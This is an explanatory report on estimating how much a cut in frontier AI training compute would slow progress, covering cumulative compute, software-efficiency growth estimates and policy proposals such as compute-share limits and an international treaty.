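# Estimating how much a cut in AI training compute slows AI progress

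## What the estimate measures and why it is wanted

Frontier AI companies train each new system with a very large amount of computation, which grows several-fold every year. If a law, a treaty or a chip shortage left them with a tenth of that computation, their systems would still improve, but more slowly. There is no settled estimate of how much more slowly. Simple calculations range from about 2.5 to more than 10 times slower, while the most developed model has a median of about 6. Most of the spread comes from how one counts the training that developers have already done, and from how much research into better algorithms slows when researchers also have less computation.

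### Training, flows and stocks

A modern AI model is a collection of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets those numbers. A computer runs the model on some data, scores the result, adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the score, and repeats this many times. All of this is arithmetic, so people measure the size of a training run by counting operations. Each addition or multiplication is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training a frontier model takes more than 10²⁴ FLOPs, or a million billion billion.

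Training compute, T, is the number of FLOP used to train frontier models per year. Cumulative training compute, C, is all the training computation up to a given date. T is a flow and C is a stock, so a cut in T slows the growth of C but does not reduce C. The same is true of a car's speed and the distance it has travelled. If a driver who has covered 300 kilometres slows from 100 kilometres an hour to 10, an hour later she will have covered 310 kilometres instead of 400.

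After a cut in yearly compute, the developer keeps its existing models and everything that went into them, but adds to its total compute more slowly. The cut factor, k, is the number that yearly compute is divided by, so k = 10 leaves a tenth of the original amount.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing power, reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic's spending is growing faster, about 4 times a year according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, and came to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. These figures are only a rough stand-in for T because they are in dollars and include the cost of serving customers.

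### Software efficiency and effective compute

Developers improve models by using more FLOP in training and by learning to get more out of each one, and counting FLOP captures only the first. Software efficiency, S, is how much one FLOP of training achieves with current algorithms and data, relative to a base year. Because S includes data, it rises if a developer filters its training text better and reaches the same result with less computation, even if the algorithm is unchanged.

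A developer that has trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP could train a better one by using 10²⁶ FLOP with the same algorithms and data. It could also produce that better model with another 10²⁵ FLOP if its researchers found methods that need only a tenth of the computation for any given result. Effective compute, E, rises tenfold in both cases. For a single training run, Epoch AI defines it as the training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency.

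For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b (2025) took about the same amount of computation to train, but gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Training compute cannot account for the difference, so it counts as a gain in software efficiency.

The rest of this report uses effective compute as its measure of capability. This is a simplification, because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so no single multiplier describes them. But any estimate of this kind needs to put hardware and ideas on one scale, and effective compute does that. For example, if a developer's training compute grows 4 times a year and its software efficiency 10 times (illustrative figures, though not absurd), its effective compute grows 40 times a year.

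### R&D compute

Training the final version of a model is only part of what a developer's research side does with its chips. R&D compute has three uses:

- experiments, in which researchers try out ideas, mostly at small scale, to see which are worth adopting;
- automated researchers, meaning AI agents that write code, run experiments and interpret the results;
- final training runs, which produce the models that the company releases or uses itself.

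Inference for customers, the computation that goes into answering their queries, falls outside the definition.

Most R&D compute spending goes to work other than final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) draws on evidence disclosed when two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public. Before a final run starts, a company has already used a great deal of compute on experiments at various scales, on generating synthetic data and on models it never releases.

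A cut in R&D compute slows progress in two ways. Fewer FLOP go into each year's models, and software efficiency improves more slowly because laboratories run fewer experiments. The first effect is simple to state, because a tenth of the compute allows a tenth of the training. The second is much harder, because a laboratory that can run only a tenth of its experiments will drop the least promising ones first and lose less than nine tenths of its discoveries.

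How a company divides its chips between R&D and serving customers also matters, because several proposals would regulate that split. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. The inference figure is approximate because it was calculated from reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%. By these estimates, R&D took about 60% of the total.

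### Slowdown and delay

The slowdown factor, N, is the time between two capability milestones with the cut, divided by the time between the same two milestones without it. A delay is a difference in dates: how many years later the second milestone arrives. If the interval would have lasted D years at full speed, then

delay = (N − 1) × D.

The same factor therefore gives very different delays, depending on how far apart the milestones are.

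| Slowdown factor | A one-year interval becomes | Delay | A five-year interval becomes | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 years | 1.5 years | 12.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 6 | 6 years | 5 years | 30 years | 25 years |
| 10 | 10 years | 9 years | 50 years | 45 years |

The same delay can also correspond to different slowdown factors. A five-year delay is a sixfold slowdown if the interval would have taken one year, and a twofold slowdown if it would have taken five. Some published estimates are given as delays and others as slowdown factors. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), for instance, estimates how much later AI systems will manage tasks of a given length if compute growth slows. Comparing such a result with a slowdown factor requires knowing the starting date, the two milestones and what would have happened without the compute slowdown.

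### Who wants the number

This was mainly a technical question for forecasters until it became a practical one in 2026. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would require, but do not ask anyone to slow down now.

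Several groups have described how a slowdown in AI progress could work. All of their proposals involve compute because inspectors can find chips and check what they are doing. The groups want to gain time, and a slowdown factor lets them estimate how much time a given restriction on chips would gain.

The most detailed of these plans is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario written as a recommendation, which the nonprofit forecasting group AI Futures Project released in July 2026. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best humans at everything, from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's writers, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim is to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

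Under Plan A, new training and research would happen only in data centres that publish their activity and admit inspectors from several countries, the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Lawfare. Customers' queries would run privately in separate centres, where limits on the connections between chips would make training very inefficient. The two governments would also jointly raise a ceiling on AI capability. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), they would pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts.

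The slowdown factor implied by the scenario's ten-year delay depends on the start date. Measured from July 2026, progress that would have taken about three and a half years takes thirteen and a half, a little under 4 times as long. Measured from the start of 2029, roughly when the president in the scenario has to choose a course, one year of progress takes eleven, or 11 times as long.

The same group, AI Futures Project, followed the employees' statement with tentative proposals for the United States alone. Its *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above some capability level comes into existence, and lists four options. The government could order a temporary pause. It could set minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish, which leaves 5% for improving capabilities. It could allow only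 models that finished training at least about nine months earlier to assist in AI research. Or it could cap the risk a company may run, as judged by outside assessors.

Minimum shares translate fairly directly into a cut factor. If a company with Anthropic's 2025 split had to reduce R&D from 60% to 5% of its compute, that would be about a 12-fold cut. The group assumes that the published safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which would make the cut closer to 6-fold. A milder rule, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) list among Kokotajlo's nearer-term suggestions, would reserve 80% of compute for customers and leave 20% for R&D, about a threefold cut. A tenfold cut is therefore towards the severe end of the range people are proposing.

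How much time a regulator would gain from a cut in training compute depends heavily on the slowdown factor, N. For example, the AI Futures Project supposes that at full speed it takes a year and a half to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That stretch would last 3 years and 9 months with a slowdown factor of 2.5, 9 years with a factor of 6, and 15 years with a factor of 10.

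A third proposal goes further than either of these. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Chip clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could operate only in monitored facilities. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms.

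These limits do not convert directly into a cut factor, since they apply to the size of a single run and not to a year's total. Scher and colleagues include the ban on research because, under a fixed ceiling on FLOP, models could keep getting more capable as software efficiency rose. An estimate for a tenfold cut in compute covers only the slowdown in research that comes from having fewer chips, so a treaty that also banned the research should slow progress more.

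The estimate can also be used in reverse, to judge how much extra compute would speed up AI progress. Plan A holds back software while the world goes on building data centres, so if the agreement collapsed, developers would resume the race with far more compute than they had when they stopped. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from Forethought, another research organisation, puts the growth at about 100 times by 2033 and a further 100 times by 2040. It also cites an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, the period when AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, about 5 times faster. Kokotajlo's own guess on Lawfare was lower, at about 3 times faster with 10 times the compute and about 3 times slower with a tenth of it. He offered it loosely, in conversation, and the effects of adding and removing compute may not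 be so symmetrical.

Still, the gap between 3 and 5 widens quickly, because the factor compounds with every tenfold step. By 2040 there would have been four such steps. Development that once took a year would then take four or five days with a factor of 3, and about 14 hours with a factor of 5.

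## Specifying the cut and converting it into cumulative compute

The estimated slowdown from a tenfold cut depends on several choices, some of which matter more than the size of the cut. The cut might apply only to final training runs or to all research, and it might lower the compute a developer uses today or only stop it from rising. The baseline might be a world where compute would have kept growing or one where it would have stayed flat. The estimate also depends on which two capability levels mark the start and end of the period being measured.

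### Which compute the cut removes

A developer that loses nine tenths of its R&D compute must divide the rest among experiments, automated researchers and final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. With a tenth of that budget, OpenAI could have trained the same models at full size, but it would have had nothing left for the experiments it used to work out how to train them. Or it could have trained no new models and kept about a ninth of its other research compute.

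The running example reduces all three uses of compute by the same factor, so T and the compute for experiments both fall tenfold. A real developer would look for the mix of cuts that slowed it least, so equal cuts probably overstate the slowdown a little.

A rule that limited only final training runs would be much weaker. If OpenAI had cut those runs tenfold in 2024, it would have freed $450 million, or 9% of its R&D compute, which its researchers could have spent on more experiments. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, recommends limiting all R&D compute because a cap on training runs does not directly restrain the search for better algorithms. He would keep a cap on single runs only as a backstop against evasion. He also opposes a moratorium on data centres because it would hold back the use of existing AI as much as the development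 of new AI.

Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per training run, about 500 times less than the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates xAI used to train Grok 4. T could fall by much less than a factor of 500, because a developer could carry out many permitted runs in a year.

### From a rule to a cut factor

Some rules would set the share of compute that a company may use for R&D. If its total compute stays the same, the cut factor is

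k = R&D share before ÷ R&D share after.

A rule that leaves 20% of compute for R&D gives a cut factor of k = 3 for a company that starts with about 60% in R&D, as Anthropic did in 2025. The same rule would give k = 2.5 for OpenAI, which Epoch AI estimates divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference that year. These splits are shares of spending, which can differ from shares of FLOP because chips sit idle more often during experiments, between runs or after a failed job, than during a large training run.

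If total compute changes too, k is R&D compute before the cut divided by R&D compute after it. Suppose a developer with 100 units of compute uses 60 of them for R&D, and a chip shortage leaves it with 10 units in total. If it keeps the same split, it has 6 units for R&D and the cut is tenfold. If it stops serving customers and puts all 10 units into R&D, the cut is only sixfold, though few companies could go without the revenue for long.

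A limit on R&D's share of compute also allows more R&D compute as a company's total compute grows. If the total quadruples every year, a company whose share was cut from 60% to 20% would be back at its original amount of R&D compute after nine and a half months, though still below what it would have had without the limit. Even after a tenfold cut, it would take 20 months. To keep T at a tenth of its old level, the regulator needs an absolute limit or a share limit that shrinks as total compute grows. The AI Futures Project lists both percentage and absolute limits as possible designs. felipecalerof prefers caps that rise slowly, which would deliberately ease the cut.

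### A lower level or an end to growth

A growth stop differs from a cut because it holds T at its current level (k = 1), so the developer loses only the increases it would otherwise have had. The task-length forecasts by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), for example, concern slower growth rather than a lower level.

A government ban on sales of new AI chips would be close to a growth stop. Developers would keep the chips they have, and capacity would even go on rising for a while, because newly sold chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses a lag of one or two quarters between sale and operation. To lower the level of compute, someone would have to switch chips off or move them to other work.

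### The baseline and the milestones

The slowdown factor also depends on how T would have changed without the cut. With a frozen baseline, T would have stayed at its level on the day of the cut, while with a growing baseline it would have kept growing 4x per year.

A frozen baseline isolates the effect of having less compute, because compute is flat in both cases and only its level differs. It also describes a world where compute growth was about to end anyway for lack of money, electricity or chips. The median of about 6 from the most developed model assumes a frozen baseline. A government that wants to know how long its policy would delay a system needs a baseline that grows for as long as compute would have grown without the policy.

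The developer's capability on the day of the cut is a convenient first milestone because the timelines with and without the cut then start together. The second milestone could be a fixed multiple of effective compute or a specified ability, such as fully automating software engineering. Its distance from the first matters because training compute used before the cut makes up most of the developer's cumulative total soon after the cut and much less of it later.

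### All past training as months of current training

Suppose training compute has grown exponentially at rate g for a long time, and write T₀ for its level on the day of the cut. At a time s, which is negative before the cut, training compute was T₀e^(gs). Adding up everything until the cut gives

C₀ = ∫ T₀e^(gs) ds from −∞ to 0 = T₀/g.

When T quadruples each year, g is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.386, and C₀ is 0.72 × T₀. The developer's cumulative training compute therefore equals a little under nine months of training at the current rate. The developer used three quarters of that compute in the last 12 months and most of the rest in the 12 months before that.

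With a frozen baseline, an uncut developer adds T₀ every year, and a developer whose compute fell by a factor of k adds T₀/k. After t years their cumulative compute is

without the cut: T₀ × (1/g + t)

with the cut: T₀ × (1/g + t/k).

T₀ cancels when one divides the first by the second, so the ratio depends only on the growth rate, the cut factor and the time:

ratio = (1/g + t) / (1/g + t/k).

If T₀ is 10²⁷ FLOP a year, for example, the developer's cumulative compute is 7.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the day of the cut. A year later, it would be 1.72 × 10²⁷ FLOP without the cut and 8.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP with it, a ratio of 2.1.

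| Years after the cut | Cumulative compute without the cut, in years of T₀ | With a tenfold cut | Ratio, k = 10 | Ratio, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.82 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.72 | 0.92 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 5.72 | 1.22 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 10.72 | 1.72 | 6.2 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 20.72 | 2.72 | 7.6 | 2.8 |

A tenfold cut in yearly compute therefore produces only about a twofold gap in cumulative compute after a year. The ratio approaches 10 slowly as the old stock becomes a smaller part of the total, passing 5 after almost six years and 9 after 58 years.

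These ratios compare cumulative compute with and without the cut on the same date, while the slowdown factor N compares the times at which a developer reaches the same capability. The developer doubles its cumulative compute in 0.72 years without the cut and in 7.2 years with it. If algorithms never improved and capability depended only on cumulative compute, N would be 10 throughout, even though the compute ratio after one year is 2.1.

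### The same year with a growing baseline

If T had kept growing fourfold a year without the cut, cumulative compute would also have grown fourfold over the year, from 0.72 to 2.89 years of T₀. The developer with the cut still has 0.82, so the ratio after one year is 3.5 instead of 2.1.

The factor of 3.5 is the product of two losses. Ending growth reduces the developer's cumulative compute by a factor of 1.7 relative to what it would have had, and lowering the level reduces it by another factor of 2.1. The loss from ending growth soon becomes the larger one, reaching a factor of about 129 after five years, compared with 4.7 for the lower level.

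In a third case, T falls to a tenth of its previous level and then resumes growing fourfold each year. This happens under a fixed limit on the R&D share if the company's total compute keeps rising.

| Ratio of cumulative compute, k = 10 | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat without the cut, flat with it | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Growing without the cut, flat with it | 3.5 | 12.5 | 605 |
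| Growing without the cut, growing with it | 3.1 | 6.4 | 9.9 |

If both developers' compute grows, the ratio of their cumulative compute gets close to 10 within five years, but the developer with the cut is never much more than 20 months behind, the time compute takes to grow tenfold. It would take about 2.5 years to reach the cumulative compute that an uncut developer has after one year, and about 6.7 years to reach what an uncut developer has after five. Counting compute alone, the slowdown factor falls from 2.5 to 1.3, because a temporary drop in level followed by normal growth causes a fixed delay rather than a lasting slowdown.

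The figure of 605 requires training compute to grow about a thousandfold in five years, which the evidence on chips and construction makes very unlikely, so it should not be taken as a forecast. A growing baseline is reasonable for a year or two, but needs a slower growth rate after that.

### Which past training counts

The formula adds up all past training, but some of it may no longer help the developer. The narrowest alternative counts only the run that produced the developer's best current model. This gives odd results when methods change, as they did between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less compute. OpenAI had found that more post-training, the later stage in which a model learns skills such as step-by-step reasoning, could replace much of the pre-training, the long first stage on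 general text. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training matches one with $200 million of pre-training.

Counting only the latest training run leaves out most of the compute that went into a model. By that measure, OpenAI's compute stock would have fallen between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, even though its models got better at coding and many other tasks and its total spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

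A wider choice is to count the model's whole lineage, meaning the base model it started from and all the training on top. Denain and Wu similarly count a base model's compute once, even if the developer released both the base model and a fine-tuned version. But it is hard to say where a lineage ends, because a large model can generate text that a smaller one trains on. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's training compute should include the larger one's. If so, much of a developer's earlier training stays in the stock, even when the developer starts a new model from scratch.

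The broadest definition of cumulative compute, which C = T/g uses, counts every run the developer has done, including failed and unreleased ones. This total is an upper limit on the past training that can still be useful. Runs by different companies don't add up in the same way, because two companies that each train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP don't together have a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The formula therefore works best for one leading developer at a time.

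The choice has a large effect soon after the cut. If only half of past training still counts, the stock equals 0.36 years of current training and the one-year ratio rises from 2.1 to 3.0. If a quarter counts, the one-year ratio is 4.2, and if none does, the ratio is 10 from the start. Halving the stock changes the ratio as much as doubling the time since the cut, so if a developer keeps half its past training, its ratio after one year is the one the table gives for two years.

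### How fast training compute and chips are growing

The assumption that T grows by a factor of 4 a year is a round number within the range of the evidence. Training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). But that trend is for individual runs, and part of it comes from runs lasting longer. Epoch AI estimates that their length has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. A run that takes twice as long on the same chips uses twice the FLOP, but no more FLOP per year. If developers carry out as many runs at once as before, the FLOP they use per year therefore grows by a factor of about 3.6 a year (5 divided by 1.4).

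Training runs cannot keep getting longer. Chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer gains little from a run of more than about nine months, because it could get a better result by starting later with better ones. On current trends, frontier runs will reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, the compute used per run can keep growing fivefold a year only if developers add chips faster.

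OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, which also supports a value of 4. The training compute of the most capable models suggests a lower value. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than 3 times its training compute, because developers were getting more from post-training. But T covers all frontier training in a year, so it could still have grown much faster than the compute used per model.

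The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the leading developers' compute. Epoch AI reported in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

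Those figures are for sales. Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of all AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, but in November 2026 its *Data Insights* put the latest year's growth at 2.6 times. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, growth in total capacity will settle at the same rate, because each year's new chips add more capacity than all the older ones combined.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than this by taking a larger share of the world's chips. They had about 15 to 20% of the operating total at the end of 2025. As an illustration, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* assumes they start at 20% and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. They would then hold about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. After that they could grow only as fast as the chip supply. Keeping up fourfold growth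 from there would require the whole industry's investment, which is approaching $1 trillion a year, to more than double every year.

### Lead times

Growth is also likely to slow because larger projects take longer. Using figures up to mid-2025, Epoch AI estimates how long it takes to go from planning a new AI model to deploying it at different levels of investment. A developer that needs less than $30 million of compute can rent it almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year, and building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. A project of $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three years because the developer may need its own power plant. One of around $300 billion takes four to five years because the chip industry would have to build new factories.

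Each tenfold increase in scale thus adds about a year to the lead time. Investors who want to see returns before paying for the next step have to wait longer each time. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2 times a year, and at that rate it would have had a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI expects it to reach that level around 2035, which means the dollar value of its compute would grow about 1.5 times a year. Chip performance per dollar has been improving about 1.5 times a year, so computing power would grow a little over 2 times a year.

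So far, spending has grown faster than this, as with OpenAI's threefold increase for 2026, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Developers can also shift compute from other uses to training, which Epoch AI thought could sustain fivefold growth in training runs for another year or two. But most very large sites still take about two years to build, so much of the capacity that will open in the next two years is already under construction. This makes a growing baseline fairly predictable over that period and much less so afterwards.

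### The example at a slower growth rate

If the leading developers' training compute grew only as fast as chip sales, at 2.5 times a year, g would be 0.916. All past training would then equal 1.09 years of training at the current rate, instead of 0.72. The table gives the ratios for a tenfold cut under this growth rate, the running example's rate, and the fivefold annual growth of individual training runs.

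| Growth of T before the cut | Past training, in years of T₀ | Ratio after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 1 year, growing baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 0.62 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| 4 times a year | 0.72 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| 2.5 times a year | 1.09 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 2.3 |

Slower growth makes the ratios smaller because the developer has done more of its training in earlier years, which the cut does not affect. The growth rate makes little difference in the first year with a frozen baseline, but it matters much more with a growing baseline because it also determines how much compute the developer would have gained without the cut.

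The last row assumes that compute has been growing 2.5x a year for a long time. If it had grown 4x a year until a year before the cut and 2.5x during that last year, past training would equal 0.94 years of training at the current rate, and the one-year ratio with a frozen baseline would be 1.9.

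## Measuring the current rate of algorithmic progress

Software efficiency is much harder to measure than training compute. In the running example it grows by a factor of 10 each year, and the slowdown model whose median is about 6 uses the same figure. Published estimates of the annual factor range from about 3 to 60, and progress seems to have sped up since researchers made most of them.

### Holding capability fixed

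The usual method is to pick a level of capability and find how much training compute developers needed to reach it at different dates. If one model reached the level with C₁ FLOP and another reached it t years later with C₂ FLOP, then

growth in software efficiency per year = (C₁ / C₂)^(1/t).

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B used about a tenth of the training compute of the company's Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher, seven and a half months later. That is an efficiency improvement of about 40 times a year. Epoch AI calculates a much lower rate, 2 to 5 times a year, from the MMLU scores of GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, which came out five years apart.

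Estimates from single pairs of models vary so much that researchers prefer larger datasets. Some draw a line through the models that used the least training compute at each capability level. Others fit a statistical model that relates compute, capability and release date. Both methods require each model's release date, training compute and capability, and developers often keep the compute secret.

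Capability is also hard to measure. Benchmarks stop being informative once models score close to full marks, so many studies instead use perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. But perplexity misses improvements in post-training, as *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) points out. These include the methods behind reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

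### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Compute efficiency therefore rose by a factor of a little under 3 each year, for a total gain of about 22,000 times. The estimate is now historical, since the data end before the first reasoning models and leave out post-training.

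In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls. Scher measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several levels on the index, Scher fitted a trend line to the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median trend was a 16-fold fall in compute per year, and a subjectively weighted average gave a fall of about 60-fold per year.

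Ho and colleagues estimated the rate of algorithmic progress again in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), using three methods that gave 6x, 10x and 20x a year. Whitfill and colleagues, who forecast task lengths, estimated 3x a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6, 10 or 20 | 2–400 |
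| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3 | 2–40 |
| Scher | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60, overall guess 20 | 2–200 |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10 | 2–50 |

The ranges are a mix of 80% and 95% intervals, except for the 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, where 2 to 400 is the spread of one method's results. Even these ranges may be too narrow. In 2024, Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. The figure of 10 is a judgement that takes all of this into account, and its author says it might change from day to day.

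### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher measured how fast developers reach a capability that somebody has already reached. This catch-up progress should be faster than progress at the frontier, where nobody has a better model to learn from. A follower knows that the capability is possible and may know how the leader achieved it. It can also use distillation, training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT model with 3% of its training compute, although BERT had to be trained first.

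A compute cut for the leading developers would affect progress at the frontier, so 16 to 60 times a year is probably too high a value for S. That range would suit other questions, such as how soon a small company could reproduce today's best model under the same rules.

A few inefficient models can also distort the trend. One objection to Scher's estimate is that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 used a lot of compute to make up for weak algorithms, which makes an ordinary model released afterwards look like a breakthrough. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3 and reached a similar level on the index with far less compute, but algorithms did not improve that much in a week. Scher therefore reran the analysis without the two models, and the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× per year while the median stayed at 16×.

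So those two models do not explain the high result, but the method is still fragile. Scher's estimates for individual capability levels range from 2x to about 30,000x a year. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute, which would extrapolate to more than 200 million x a year.

Post-training accounts for some of the gap between 3 and 10 times a year. Ho and Berg estimate that early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics benchmarks by as much as they would have with about 10 times more training compute. If developers made that gain over two years, it would raise a growth rate of 3 times a year to about 9.5. However, part of the gain comes from using more compute to answer each question, so that part is not a saving.

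### How much comes from better data

A tenfold efficiency gain each year is hard to reconcile with how little model design has changed. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet both are Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Better training data could account for some of the difference.

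Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used small models to measure how much compute newer data and newer model recipes save. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe and a public dataset, then trained combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Over the period, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together that is a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9 per year.

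A comparison with GPT-2 gives a similar result. Nanochat, a small open training project by the engineer Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2's performance for $73, while OpenAI spent about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, offers a guess at how this 600-fold saving breaks down: roughly 6 times from cheaper hardware, 2.5 times from tuning the code to the chips, 5 times from better algorithms and 8 times from better data. Only the better algorithms and data increase what a FLOP achieves, and together they come to 40 times in seven years, or 1.7 times a year.

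The same essay warns against counting one gain twice. In 2025 Dario Amodei guessed that algorithmic progress was about 4x a year. Suppose a company buys more chips, the share of chip capacity it can use falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company might record this as a 1.5x algorithmic gain, although it only has more working chips. If T already includes those chips, multiplying by 1.5 again overstates effective compute.

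Both of these small-scale results are far below 10 times a year. They may be a poor guide to progress in frontier models, for which Patel and Han expect careful data filtering to matter less. Patel and Han also point out that much research on model design aims to make very large runs possible, by keeping training stable or fitting it into memory. An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP doesn't measure that benefit.

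### Gains that depend on the size of the run

The low estimates from small experiments and the high ones from frontier models could both be right if new algorithms save more compute in large runs than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for evidence of this by trying to account for the 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 one innovation at a time.

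Gundlach and colleagues started with ablations, in which a researcher swaps one part of a modern model for an older version and measures how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same accuracy. They did this for several components of a small Transformer, including its activation functions and its optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's numbers during training. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual savings, including the one from replacing the LSTM (the standard design before the Transformer), gives a factor of 21.7, but the combined saving was a factor of 7.9. Published estimates for other innovations, including better data, bring the total to a factor of about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

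The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy accuracy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder target that takes more compute. The compute ratio between Transformers with and without the improvements made since 2017 barely changed with scale, so those improvements save about the same proportion of compute at any size.

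Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level the researchers use for 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers increases efficiency by a factor of 352. Another change that matters more in large runs came in 2022, when developers learned from DeepMind's Chinchilla project that they should put more of their compute into training data and less into model size. This increases efficiency by another factor of 3.7. With the remaining innovations, the total gain is a factor of 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The total is still lower than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5.

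At 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, a decade of algorithmic progress may have raised compute efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give over the same period.

The extrapolation is long. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the 2023 level. It also quotes an earlier version of the paper, which put the gain at over 20,000 times at 10²³ FLOP, so modest changes to the fit change the estimate a lot. Researchers have put far more effort into tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, which could exaggerate the gap between them. The data stop in 2023, so they do not show whether more recent innovations also depend on scale.

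### What a cut does to algorithms already known

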